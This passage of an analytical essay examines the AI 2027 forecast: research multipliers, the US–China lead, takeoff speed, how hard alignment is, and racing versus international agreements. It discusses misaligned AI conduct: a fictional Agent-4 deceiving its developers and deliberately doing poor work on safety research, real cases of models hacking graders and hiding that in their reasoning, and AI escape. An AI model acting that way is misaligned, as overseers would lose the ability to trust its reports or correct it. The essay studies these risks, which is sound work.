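The progress multiplier compares algorithmic progress with and without AI help. It includes the time experiments take to run, so it can be much lower than the AI's working speed. It leaves out gains from using more chips, which account for about half of normal AI progress and continue at their usual pace, so when algorithms improve ten times faster, AI as a whole improves only about five times faster.

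The multiplier in the story is 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain where such numbers come from in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They estimate a multiplier for each of four milestones, and how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra chips.

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median and 80% range) |
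|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human at coding for AI research, but is much faster and cheap enough to run in many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
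| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

To turn human years into calendar time, they divide by the multiplier and let it rise along the way. Take the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. Nineteen years of human research would last about nine months at a steady multiplier of 25, and less than one month at 250. If the multiplier climbs by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the time is

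(19 / 25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) ≈ 0.3 years,

or about three and a half months, which agrees with their simulation.

The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the inputs. The 80% range for the last step is 2.4 to a million years, which is close to having no estimate. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

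### What two months are worth

Multiplying a lead in calendar months by the leader's multiplier converts it to ordinary months, meaning months of algorithmic progress by human researchers alone. A two-month lead equals 100 ordinary months, or more than eight years, at a multiplier of 50. It equals 20 ordinary months at a multiplier of 10, and three at 1.5, OpenBrain's multiplier in early 2026.

The figure of 100 overstates OpenBrain's lead at the October vote, because its multiplier was only 25 in August. If the multiplier averaged 25 in August and 50 in September, the lead is about 75 months of progress at the ordinary pace. OpenBrain would give up 100 months of such progress by stopping for the next two months.

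The lead also depends on the follower's speed. In August, OpenBrain's AI multiplies its rate of progress by 25, and DeepCent's AI multiplies its rate by 10, so the gap grows by 15 ordinary months of progress each calendar month. This assumes an ordinary month means the same amount of progress at both companies. DeepCent has only half as much computing power, so it would probably be slower even without AI, and the gap would then widen faster.

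A follower that is two months behind may also need more than two months to catch up. DeepCent in August is roughly where OpenBrain was in June. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months, so it made about 35 ordinary months of progress. At a multiplier of 10, DeepCent would need three and a half months to make the same progress. On these numbers, OpenBrain could stop completely in August for three months and still be slightly ahead.

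That is more time than "two months behind" suggests, but it could easily shrink. DeepCent's multiplier would probably rise as its models improved, and another theft could close the gap immediately. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain also gives up some of its progress by going back to a weaker model. Whether three months would be long enough for the safety work depends on how hard alignment is.

Copying limits how far the leader can pull away. Suppose DeepCent can copy half of the gap every month through espionage, published papers and new recruits. The gap then stops growing at 30 ordinary months, when copying removes the 15 that OpenBrain adds each month. If DeepCent can copy only a tenth of the gap each month, the gap levels off at 150. These shares are invented, but they show that the size of a lead depends on secrecy as well as speed.

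Diminishing returns also limit takeoff speed. The multiplier compares AI with human researchers facing the same problems, so it can stay high while progress slows. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year with human research. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off at limits humans would have reached in five to ten years.

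At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would reach such limits in 37 to 73 days. It would then need more chips or a new approach to AI to keep progressing. Without either, a follower two months behind would start to catch up. The lead might be enormous for only a few weeks, and its value would depend on what the leader could do in that time. Lifland told AXRP that a leader might buy chips from companies with worse AI, since each chip would be worth far more to the leader than to them. It might also use its AI to lobby the government. Either could make the lead last. The claim that the leader could also gain military dominance is a separate assumption.

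### The dispute over computing power

The multiplier would be much higher if research didn't need chips for experiments. By definition, superhuman AI researchers are 30 times as numerous as OpenBrain's human researchers and work 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expect them to speed up progress only 25-fold, and they get there in four steps:

1. Researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own thinking. Drawing on informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut their pace to about 22% of what it would otherwise be. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
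2. Having 30 times as many researchers helps with designing, checking and interpreting experiments, but doesn't provide more chips to run them. This adds a factor of about 3.
3. Every AI researcher is as good as the company's best human, which adds a factor of about 2.5.
4. The AIs are mostly copies of one another and may share the same blind spots, which takes away roughly half of the gain.

The result is about 26. Another method, based on interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies, gives 24. Both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A third method gave 417, which the forecasters set aside as too high.

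Critics think even 25 is too much. One objection comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a task takes up 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, the whole process can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could change which work gets done. An AI that was no faster at running experiments, but chose ones that taught it five times as much, would still make progress five times faster. This answers the simple form of the objection well, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on AI's judgment about experiments.

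Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who worked on the question at Epoch AI, have a more serious objection, which concerns *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles for each doubling of total research effort. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of ability comes sooner than the one before, so progress accelerates. When it is below 1, progress slows unless companies add more chips. The forecast for AI 2027 implies an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of takeoff, put it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Erdil and Barnett think *r* is near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, so AI would improve software efficiency less than tenfold before rapid progress ended.

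Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the lower estimates mostly measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, and so miss abilities that old algorithms could never have reached. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. They also note that AI companies pay their top researchers enormous salaries. In their survey, the median answer was that a company staffed entirely with its best people would progress about six times as fast as one staffed with its median people, using the same chips. This is fair evidence that judgment can make up for scarce chips within the human range, but the forecast depends on the same being true far beyond that range.

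The team has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better judgment about experiments were the only source of improvement. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The new model also lets the supply of chips grow, which sustains progress in some of the slower cases.

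The dispute depends on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments as its general ability grows. Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody has studied this publicly. Both sides are therefore guessing at the quantity that matters most to takeoff speed.

### How long takeoff could last

Readers who remember only the dates in *AI 2027* can easily miss its uncertainty about takeoff speed. In the scenario, AI goes from being able to do most of an engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027. *AI 2027* calls this roughly a median guess and says it could plausibly happen "up to ~5x slower or faster", a range of about ten weeks to five years.

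Lifland has since come to expect a slower takeoff. He told AXRP that his median estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, and that his 80th percentile was ten years or perhaps a bit more. According to the AI Futures Project, in December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that it would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. He had raised both probabilities above his model's output because AI might also speed up chip design and manufacturing, and because companies with vast numbers of AI workers could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

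In the story, it takes nine months to get from superhuman coder to superintelligence, so a two-month lead is more than a fifth of the takeoff. The same lead is about 8% of a two-year takeoff and less than 2% of a ten-year one. OpenBrain's committee has reason to fear what DeepCent might do with two months in a nine-month takeoff, but in a ten-year one it could stop for those two months, investigate Agent-4, and probably make up the lost ground later.

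Lifland says slow takeoffs are less pressing because people can deal with them when they come. That is a good reason to prepare for a fast takeoff first, but it doesn't justify acting as though a fast one were certain. If takeoff is slow, a two-month lead may be worth little to a government that skipped safety checks to protect it.

The arrival date doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be either. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff, because if automating coding takes less effort than expected, the remaining steps probably do too. Kokotajlo isn't sure, and suspects a later takeoff might be extremely fast because the world would have built up a huge stock of chips by then.

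### Why America is ahead in the story

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains China's position in the scenario with one word, "compute". It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, and Astral Codex Ten put the American advantage at tenfold and growing.

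America's fivefold advantage in computing power doesn't guarantee a long lead, because individual companies train the models. AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10%, and China's DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China combines 10% in one project, while the leading American company has 15–20%. This reduces the fivefold national advantage to 1.5 to 2 times, and the lead to months.

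The narrow gap depends partly on China's rapid centralisation. So far China has apparently not pooled its companies' efforts, and if it doesn't, DeepCent would have far fewer chips than the story gives it. American centralisation would also widen the gap, as it does in the slowdown ending.

*Why America Wins* also argues that Chinese talent can't make up for the shortage of chips. AI Futures Project argues that even if China had two to four times as many skilled researchers, it would make little difference, since a 1,000-fold increase in workers, each as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold.

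The same numbers can also support the conclusion that having more workers matters. If every tenfold increase in workers had the same effect, each would make progress about three times faster, and a fourfold increase would make it nearly twice as fast. That is a large gain when the leading American project has at most twice as many chips. The true effect would be smaller, because part of the 25-fold speedup comes from the workers' quality rather than their number. A better reason to discount human talent is that AI will soon be doing the research, and the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips.

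Scarce computing power slows takeoff, so each month of the American lead is worth less. But it also makes American chips harder to replace with clever ideas, so the lead should last longer. Someone who accepts Erdil and Barnett's objection should therefore worry less about losing two months and be more confident that America can win them back.

Theft helps China because a stolen model provides some of the research speedup it gave its developer. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing Agent-1 would have sped up Chinese research by nearly 50%. China instead steals Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's pace. DeepCent can't use Agent-2 as well because it has fewer chips, but its speedup still goes from small to large in a few weeks. The gap then starts to widen again as OpenBrain moves on to better models.

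The size of the gap differs somewhat between the project's documents. *Why America Wins* describes China as three to six months behind through 2028, while the story puts DeepCent two months behind from August to October 2027. At a multiplier of 50, the difference between two months and six equals 200 ordinary months of progress.

### Several companies close together

OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors has weaker support than its lead over China. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, objects that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are nearly level, and that it is unrealistic for one company to lead every rival by three months or more. Harms expects the companies to stay close because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish their results, and some information leaks through espionage. In the scenario, however, better AI speeds up research, so a small lead should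 grow.

In response to Harms, Kokotajlo accepted that the race was closer than he had realised, though he thought one company might still pull a couple of months ahead within a few years. By December 2025, he had written in the AI Futures Project's update that he no longer expected any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's. Lifland said on AXRP that the team could probably have foreseen this. OpenAI was ahead in early 2024 mostly because it had started using large amounts of computing power before its rivals, and that advantage faded as they bought their own chips.

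Harms's objection is more relevant to who could slow down than to whether America is ahead of China. But it also casts some doubt on that lead, since many of the leaks that keep American companies level with each other can reach Chinese companies too. AI Futures Project itself says in *Why America Wins* that the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other because everyone constantly steals everyone else's algorithms. Secrecy would have to improve a lot before a large multiplier could produce a large and lasting lead.

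### How large the lead is now

When Kokotajlo's group graded its predictions for 2025, it found Chinese models about seven months behind. A single figure can hide large differences between skills, because a model can come close on a broad set of tests and still be well behind at hacking. A government worried about security would also want to know the gap in hacking.

If the gap is still about seven months, it is longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead at the October vote but represents far less progress. At the group's November estimate of a 1.7 multiplier, seven months equal about 12 ordinary months of progress, while OpenBrain's two months equaled about 75. A three-month gap would equal only about five ordinary months at a multiplier of 1.7, but 150 at a multiplier of 50.

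Unreleased models make the true lead even harder to measure. In *AI 2027*, the public has only versions of Agent-1 until July 2027, although OpenBrain has been running Agent-3 since the spring. By then DeepCent is using the stolen Agent-2, so anyone who compared it with OpenBrain's public model would have concluded that China was ahead. In the real world, if American companies hold back their best models three months longer than Chinese companies do, a public gap of seven months means a true gap of ten.

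It is also too early to tell whether leads grow by themselves. The leading American companies have stayed close together despite using AI heavily in their research, but copying could easily hide a small effect. A leader with a multiplier of 1.7 and a follower with 1.4 would draw apart by only 0.3 months of ordinary progress each month. With multipliers of 25 and 10, the gap would grow 50 times as fast.

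### When a small lead favours racing

Whether a leader with a small lead should race depends on whether racing would make the lead bigger. The earlier model of racing and slowing can show this if it also includes an agreement. Again, losing control counts as 1, a rival's victory counts as 0.5, and the probabilities are invented:

- If the leader races, it has a 40% chance of losing control.
- If it slows down alone, that chance falls only to 35%, because a close rival might lose control of its own AI. The rival has a 60% chance of winning. The expected loss is 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65.
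- If both sides agree to slow down, the chance of losing control falls to 20%. The rival gets time to draw level and some room to cheat, so it has a 55% chance of winning. The expected loss is 0.20 + 0.275 = 0.475.

Suppose the leader is two months ahead and pulling away, so that racing leaves the rival only a 10% chance. The expected loss from racing is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, and racing is narrowly the best choice. Suppose instead that the lead is still two months, but the rival copies everything quickly and has a 45% chance even if the leader races. The expected loss from racing is then 0.40 + 0.225 = 0.625, and the agreement is clearly better. Slowing down alone is the worst choice in both cases.

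The case for racing in this example is fragile. If better monitoring brought the rival's chance of winning under the agreement below 50%, the agreement would be better even for a leader whose lead was growing.

The two sides also tend to want an agreement at different times. In August 2027, DeepCent falls behind by another 15 months of ordinary progress every month, so Beijing has good reason to propose a treaty that Washington has little reason to accept. The talks fail in the story, as these incentives would suggest. An agreement would be easier to reach while neither side expected to pull far ahead, which is closer to the present situation.

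A slower takeoff should help by giving diplomats more time and followers more chance to copy the leader. But if takeoff is slow because chips are scarce, the United States could keep its lead for years, and an American government might see no need to negotiate.

People who want America to stay ahead already base their case on a lead that they think policy can preserve. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and warns that there is limited time to set the conditions of the competition. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project says it would prefer an international agreement, but that anyone focused on the arms race should prioritize enforcing chip controls. It expects strong enforcement to give America a comfortable lead until at least 2035. Without it, a slight lead in 2027 might shrink to almost nothing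 by 2030.

Chip controls could serve either strategy. A longer lead makes it easier for America to slow down, and America could offer to relax the controls in a negotiation. But the controls also make America more likely to pull far ahead, when its government would be least interested in a deal.

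## How hard alignment is assumed to be

A longer lead gives the United States time it could spend on safety, but how much this helps depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the country hardly needs the time, and if it takes a decade, no realistic lead is long enough. Changing the assumed difficulty of alignment can therefore reverse a recommendation even when the arrival date, takeoff speed and lead stay the same.

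### Three cases

Developers might solve alignment during ordinary development. Anthropic has proposed a procedure that would suit this case, in which researchers audit a model at several points during its development, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, rewind the fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) as far as necessary, and try again using what they learned. If each attempt takes days or weeks, even a two-month lead leaves time for a few. A long halt would remove little danger and give a rival time to catch up, so a developer that fears its rival should carry on.

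Alignment might instead need about six months of concentrated work on a nearly finished system, which is the delay Aschenbrenner has in mind. The best strategy then depends on the lead. A country two years ahead would still be well ahead after a six-month delay, but one with a seven-month lead, roughly the recent gap between American and Chinese models, would be barely ahead. On the earlier figures, DeepCent would catch up after OpenBrain had stopped for about three months, halfway through the work. OpenBrain would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

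If alignment takes five years, no lead in either narrative is long enough. A developer that stops alone will finish only a little of the work before its rival overtakes it and builds a misaligned AI. Racing is hardly better, because the winner won't control what it has built. Only a slowdown that includes every serious competitor provides enough time.

Some invented numbers show how the best choice changes. As before, losing control counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as 0.5. The rival has a 10% chance of winning if the leader races, 30% if the leader stops alone for six months, and 45% if both sides agree to slow down for years. The first column gives the chances of losing control under each strategy, in the same order, and the other columns give the expected loss.

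| | Race | Stop alone for six months | Slow down together for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary development is enough (3%, 3%, 3%) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.255 |
| Six months needed (40%, 10%, 5%) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| Years needed (70%, 65%, 20%) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.425 |

The best choice differs in each row. A unilateral pause is the best choice in the middle row and the worst in the bottom row, so an optimist and a pessimist about alignment can both oppose one for opposite reasons.

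Nobody knows which row is correct. If all three are equally likely, the joint slowdown has the lowest expected loss, at about 0.32. Racing is the best choice only if the leader is more than about 59% sure that ordinary development is enough, assuming the other two cases are equally likely. If no agreement is available, the threshold falls to 43%. Someone who doubts that China would keep a deal therefore needs less optimism about alignment to justify racing.

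### Where the proposals fall on this scale

In 2024, developers aligned their models mainly by having people rate the AI's behaviour and then training it to do more of what they rated highly. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (section IIIc, "Superalignment") that this stops working when people can't tell good behaviour from bad. In his example, a superhuman AI writes a million lines of code in a language it has invented, and no human rater can tell whether the code contains a backdoor.

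Aschenbrenner expects developers to muddle through in two stages. They first align AIs that are only somewhat smarter than people, using several methods at once. For example, an AI assistant could point out a suspicious line of code, which a person can check much more easily than a million lines. Developers may also find that an AI they have trained to be honest about easy problems stays honest about problems they can't check. He and his colleagues at OpenAI studied this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, and found that this closed some, but not all, of the performance gap between them. In the second stage, AIs that developers have good reason to trust do the research needed to align much smarter ones.

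This puts his strategy in the middle row of the table, because it needs a solution within a lead of about two years. But he gives good reasons to worry about the second stage. Automated alignment research might fall behind capabilities research because it has fewer clear measures of success. If it falls behind, his strategy belongs in the bottom row and the lead is too short.

Plan A's decade-long slowdown is designed for the bottom row. According to Axios, the plan is also meant to give governments time to make policy and to limit job losses and the concentration of power. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could support the plan for those reasons, but would have less reason to accept the risk of China catching up.

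The two endings of *AI 2027* fit the middle row. OpenBrain loses control when it spends no extra time on alignment, and keeps control when it spends a few months.

### How alignment succeeds in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain gets from the committee's vote to an aligned AI in about three months. In October 2027, it cuts off the shared memory of half a million copies of Agent-4, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it five times as much alignment expertise. After shutting Agent-4 down, the team builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, because its training encourages much the same goals, but people can read its thoughts, so it can't plot effectively.

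The researchers then try many training methods on Safer-1 and read its reasoning to see which of the intended principles it has learned. By January 2028, this has produced Safer-2, which is aligned and has readable reasoning. Safer-2 helps people oversee Safer-3, whose thinking they can no longer follow directly, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4 by April. Even then, some researchers beg for more time, because AIs wrote most of the tests that Safer-4 has passed.

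A lot has to go right. A readable AI has to be capable enough to be useful, the researchers have to find a good training method within weeks, and each AI in the chain has to judge its successor correctly. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a similar complaint about Google's April 2025 safety plan. It lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

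That calculation is probably too pessimistic, since a company that is careful about one condition is likely to be careful about the others. The essay also points out that a condition is easier to satisfy when there are several ways to do it. In the story, for example, OpenBrain doesn't have to align Safer-1, because reading its thoughts is enough to keep it under control.

*AI 2027* says the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, Max Harms finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in it. Several of these objections are about politics or what Agent-4 would do, rather than about alignment research. Harms doubts that either president would take misalignment so seriously, expects any country that goes back to older models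 to be overtaken, and thinks Agent-4 would have escaped in advance because it would have read *AI 2027* and known that the committee might shut it down.

Harms's technical objection is more relevant here. If developers keep choosing the AIs that seem safe, they may end up with AIs that are good at seeming safe. OpenBrain sensibly avoids training Safer-1's written thoughts to look nice, but its researchers still read those thoughts to decide which training methods to keep, so the danger remains.

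Harms thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that even this would be extremely hard. *Success without dignity*, an older essay, argues that humanity has a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. These views are closer than they seem, because the essay doesn't depend on OpenBrain's particular sequence of successes. But a fair chance of getting lucky is not a reason to race or to slow down, so the committee needs to know how much a few months would improve the odds.

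The scenario gives OpenBrain three months for alignment because the team couldn't find a realistic way to give it longer, not because they forecast that alignment would take three months.

### How much of the work AI can do

A few months can be enough in the story because AIs do most of the research. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. The time alignment takes is roughly the time people would need alone, divided by how much AI speeds them up. Work that would take people ten years takes six months if AI speeds it up 20-fold, but five years if people have to check everything carefully and the speedup is only twofold. The same technical problem can therefore belong in the middle row or the bottom row, depending on how far people can trust the AI helping them.

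People can check some alignment research by running experiments or verifying formal proofs. Arguments about how a much smarter AI would behave are harder to check, and an AI that wanted to mislead its developers could do so through these arguments. Agent-4 does this by deliberately doing poor work on the small part of the research that might expose it.

On AXRP, Filan asked Lifland why people fail to align Agent-4 in the race ending, yet Agent-4 aligns its successor at the first attempt. Lifland accepts that if alignment is hard for people, it should also be somewhat hard for AIs, but says Agent-4 can probably put in at least a thousand times as much effort, after adjusting for quality. It might also be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to give it different ones.

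This answer is reasonable and somewhat hopeful. If enough AI effort can solve alignment on Agent-4's behalf, similar effort from a trustworthy AI could probably solve it for people. The difficulty is getting the first trustworthy AI, or making an untrustworthy one do honest work.

Alignment may also get harder as AI becomes more capable. *Could we automate AI alignment research* argues that in "hard worlds" the difficulty rises so quickly that safety research can keep up only if developers limit capabilities. If so, speeding up all research 20-fold doesn't help much, because the problem gets harder as the means of solving it improve. In that case OpenBrain would have to stop at Safer-2 for a while, but in the story it has a superintelligence three months later.

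### Reasoning that people can read

Whether people can trust an AI depends partly on whether they can follow its thinking. In *AI 2027*, they lose this ability in March 2027, when OpenBrain introduces neuralese. Much of the scenario depends on this technical detail, though a general reader might skip it.

*AI 2027* explains why a company might want a language model to feed its internal state back into itself instead of reasoning in text. A model can do only a limited amount of thinking before it produces its next token (a word or part of a word), so to reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. The internal state consists of thousands of numbers, and feeding it back directly could carry more than 1,000 times as much.

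Neuralese slows training. A model that reasons in text can learn to predict every word of a known sentence at once, but a model that uses neuralese has to process the words one after another. AI 2027 states that, as of April 2025, no leading company was known to have put neuralese into its best models, and forecasts that doing so would become worthwhile by April 2027. Harms thinks that would take a breakthrough and regards it as a major uncertainty.

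The load-bearing assumption is that people can't learn what the AI is planning by reading its thoughts. Neuralese is a replaceable detail, because the committee would know just as little about the AI's plans if AIs developed an efficient artificial language that people can't follow, or if companies trained the English reasoning to look nice until it no longer revealed much.

If that assumption is false, most of the October dilemma disappears. OpenBrain's staff could read Agent-4's plans to deceive them, and the committee would have something close to proof. Alignment would probably also take less time, because researchers could see at once which training methods had worked, as they do with Safer-1. Even a short delay might then be enough.

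In the story, keeping the AI's reasoning readable slows research. Agent-4 was speeding up research 70-fold when OpenBrain shut it down, while Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold. For every month OpenBrain uses Safer-1 instead, it gives up 50 months of progress at the ordinary human pace. A company with a comfortable lead can accept this slowdown, but a company in a close race will be tempted not to. If neuralese turns out to be this useful, keeping AI reasoning readable may require an agreement among competitors, even if it is technically easy.

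Aschenbrenner makes nearly the same assumption. Situational Awareness says the first AIs to reach human level may well think in English, which he calls extraordinarily helpful for catching a scheming model. But he expects superintelligence to "almost certainly not think out loud" by the end of the intelligence explosion. Even OpenBrain's careful researchers give up readable reasoning in February 2028, with Safer-3. In both accounts, readable reasoning is valuable mainly because it gives people a limited time to align an AI that can help with the next one.

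### What current models show

Written reasoning has already exposed some misbehaviour. In early 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a model in training was hacking the system that graded its work, and *AI 2027* notes that they caught it partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts too heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

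Models also leave things out of their written reasoning without any such pressure. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. These are poor results, but a model can use a hint without much thought. A long plot against its developers would take many steps of reasoning, and a model without neuralese would find it hard to work through them without writing some down.

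The written reasoning of 2025 models was informative but incomplete, and careless training could easily make it less informative. These results may not apply to the models of late 2026. They support a fairly undemanding recommendation, that companies should avoid training a model's reasoning to look good, but they don't show that reasoning will stay readable until superintelligence.

AI companies have since disclosed incidents in which their agents broke rules or got around safeguards. These incidents show that present training methods often fail, but not how hard alignment is. They could occur in any of the three cases, because developers might fix the cause in a week or never fully understand it. Many known failures also look more like Agent-3 than Agent-4, with a model cheating at its assigned task rather than secretly pursuing its own goals.

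How models respond to repairs would be better evidence of how hard alignment is. If developers retrain a model to fix a problem and it doesn't reappear in new and harder tests, ordinary development may be enough. If the problem keeps returning in forms that are harder to detect, alignment is probably harder. Under Anthropic's procedure, researchers who keep failing in consistent ways are supposed to change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

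### Plans for different amounts of time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has set out separate plans for different levels of political will and lead time. This division is sensible because a lead gives no time for safety work unless someone is willing to use it that way. Lifland described a simple model on AXRP that includes both factors. In his model, the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, relative to what it would use to develop AI at full speed, and on how well its leaders make decisions. He doubts such a model is useful yet, because nobody has a good way to estimate how likely an AI is to be misaligned in the first place.

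People with little time also have to decide when to use it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers this for a situation it calls Plan C, where the general idea is to keep developing AI up to a chosen level of capability and only then pause. This accepts some risk of losing control earlier in return for more time to make it safe to hand work over to AI. The pause should perhaps come sooner if developers might be unable to control anything smarter than their current AI, and a large lead could also change the timing.

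Saving the time for later makes sense if research on nearly finished systems is much more useful than research on today's. Harms, writing for MIRI, disputes this, arguing that a pause years ago might have left researchers with nothing realistic to study, but that they now do useful work on existing models and there is no longer a need to rush ahead to find out what the problem looks like. If Harms is right, an early pause wastes much less time than Plan C implies, and it avoids the risk of going too far before stopping.

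The amount of warning also matters, because governments need longer to act than companies do. If audits keep failing, a company can begin a six-month halt within days. Governments need longer to arrange a multi-year slowdown, and by the time enough audits have failed to convince them, a fast takeoff may be nearly over. Anyone who sees a serious chance that alignment will take years therefore has reason to prepare an agreement before knowing whether it will be necessary.

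## Assumptions about decisive advantage, defence and international agreements

Suppose two advisers to an American president agree that AGI will arrive in 2029, that takeoff will last a year, that America is seven months ahead of China, and that alignment needs six months of extra work. They could still disagree about what to do. An adviser who thinks the lead would let America disarm China, and that nobody could check whether China was keeping a treaty, will want to stay ahead. One who expects China to sabotage American data centres before that could happen, and who thinks inspectors can verify compliance by counting chips, will want to negotiate.

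Their disagreement involves three further premises: that the leader can turn its lead into a decisive advantage, that defence stays weak while attack improves, and that governments can't reach or verify an agreement in time. These premises get much less attention than the arrival date, though changing any one of them can reverse a recommendation.

### What the winner does next

A decisive advantage is a capability gap large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Aschenbrenner infers from the Gulf War that a few years' lead in superintelligence would provide one. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, has asked people who want America to win the race what the winner does next. If China builds AGI six months after America does, America has gained only six months, unless it uses that time to stop China from catching up or to make catching up useless.

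The United States could attack Chinese data centres and chip factories, try to disable China's nuclear weapons, or threaten to do so. The precedent is discouraging, because it was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb. The comparison is imperfect, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. A superintelligence might find a way to disarm an enemy without killing anyone, but a president would have to trust an untested plan, probably written by an AI, against a country that could destroy American cities if the plan failed.

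*AI 2027* answers Gwern's question. In the slowdown ending, China's AI systems sabotage the Communist Party's attempts to suppress protests around 2030, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. This works because China's AI is misaligned and has made a deal with America's, so America would have needed another way to win if DeepCent had built an obedient AI.

A leader might also win without attacking anyone. On the figures given earlier for August 2027, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent grows by 15 months of ordinary progress every month, so America could keep going until nobody could threaten it. This requires the lead to keep growing long enough for America to build factories and weapons as well as better algorithms, and China to wait in the meantime.

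Advocates of racing can reply that their aim is defensive, and that America doesn't need a plan for using a decisive advantage if it fears that China has one. This is a good reply, but if nuclear weapons would stop America from exploiting a six-month lead, they would probably stop China too. In the earlier model of racing and slowing, a rival's victory was half as bad as losing control of AI. If that victory means only that China is ahead for a while, it might be a tenth as bad. Slowing down then adds 0.02 of expected loss from the rival instead of 0.10, and the case for racing nearly disappears.

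### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the premise of decisive advantage and argue that it counts against racing. A race makes sense, they say, if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power and if governments understand this and act rationally. But the same assumptions make the race dangerous in three ways:

- A rival that expects to be permanently at America's mercy has a strong reason to attack before that happens.
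- An AI powerful enough to defeat a major state is also powerful enough to do terrible damage if its developers lose control of it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that.
- Whoever commands such an AI could use it against courts, legislatures and voters at home, so America might win the race and lose its democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so it has a reason to race even when it is sure its rival will hold back. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears the other won't. Verification can solve a trust dilemma by removing that fear.

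The argument about war is the hardest to reject, because doing so means dropping one of the assumptions used to justify the race. If Chinese leaders wouldn't notice that America was about to dominate them, they aren't the well-informed rivals who made the race seem necessary. The argument about control is weaker because it needs the separate assumption that alignment is difficult. Someone can consistently believe that superintelligence will be overwhelmingly powerful but easy to align, in which case its power is no reason to expect its developers to lose control.

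A supporter of racing could also accept all three dangers and argue that losing would be worse. This argument is coherent, but it supports racing only if no verifiable agreement is available. *The Manhattan Trap* thus shifts much of the dispute from military power to whether an agreement can be verified.

### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

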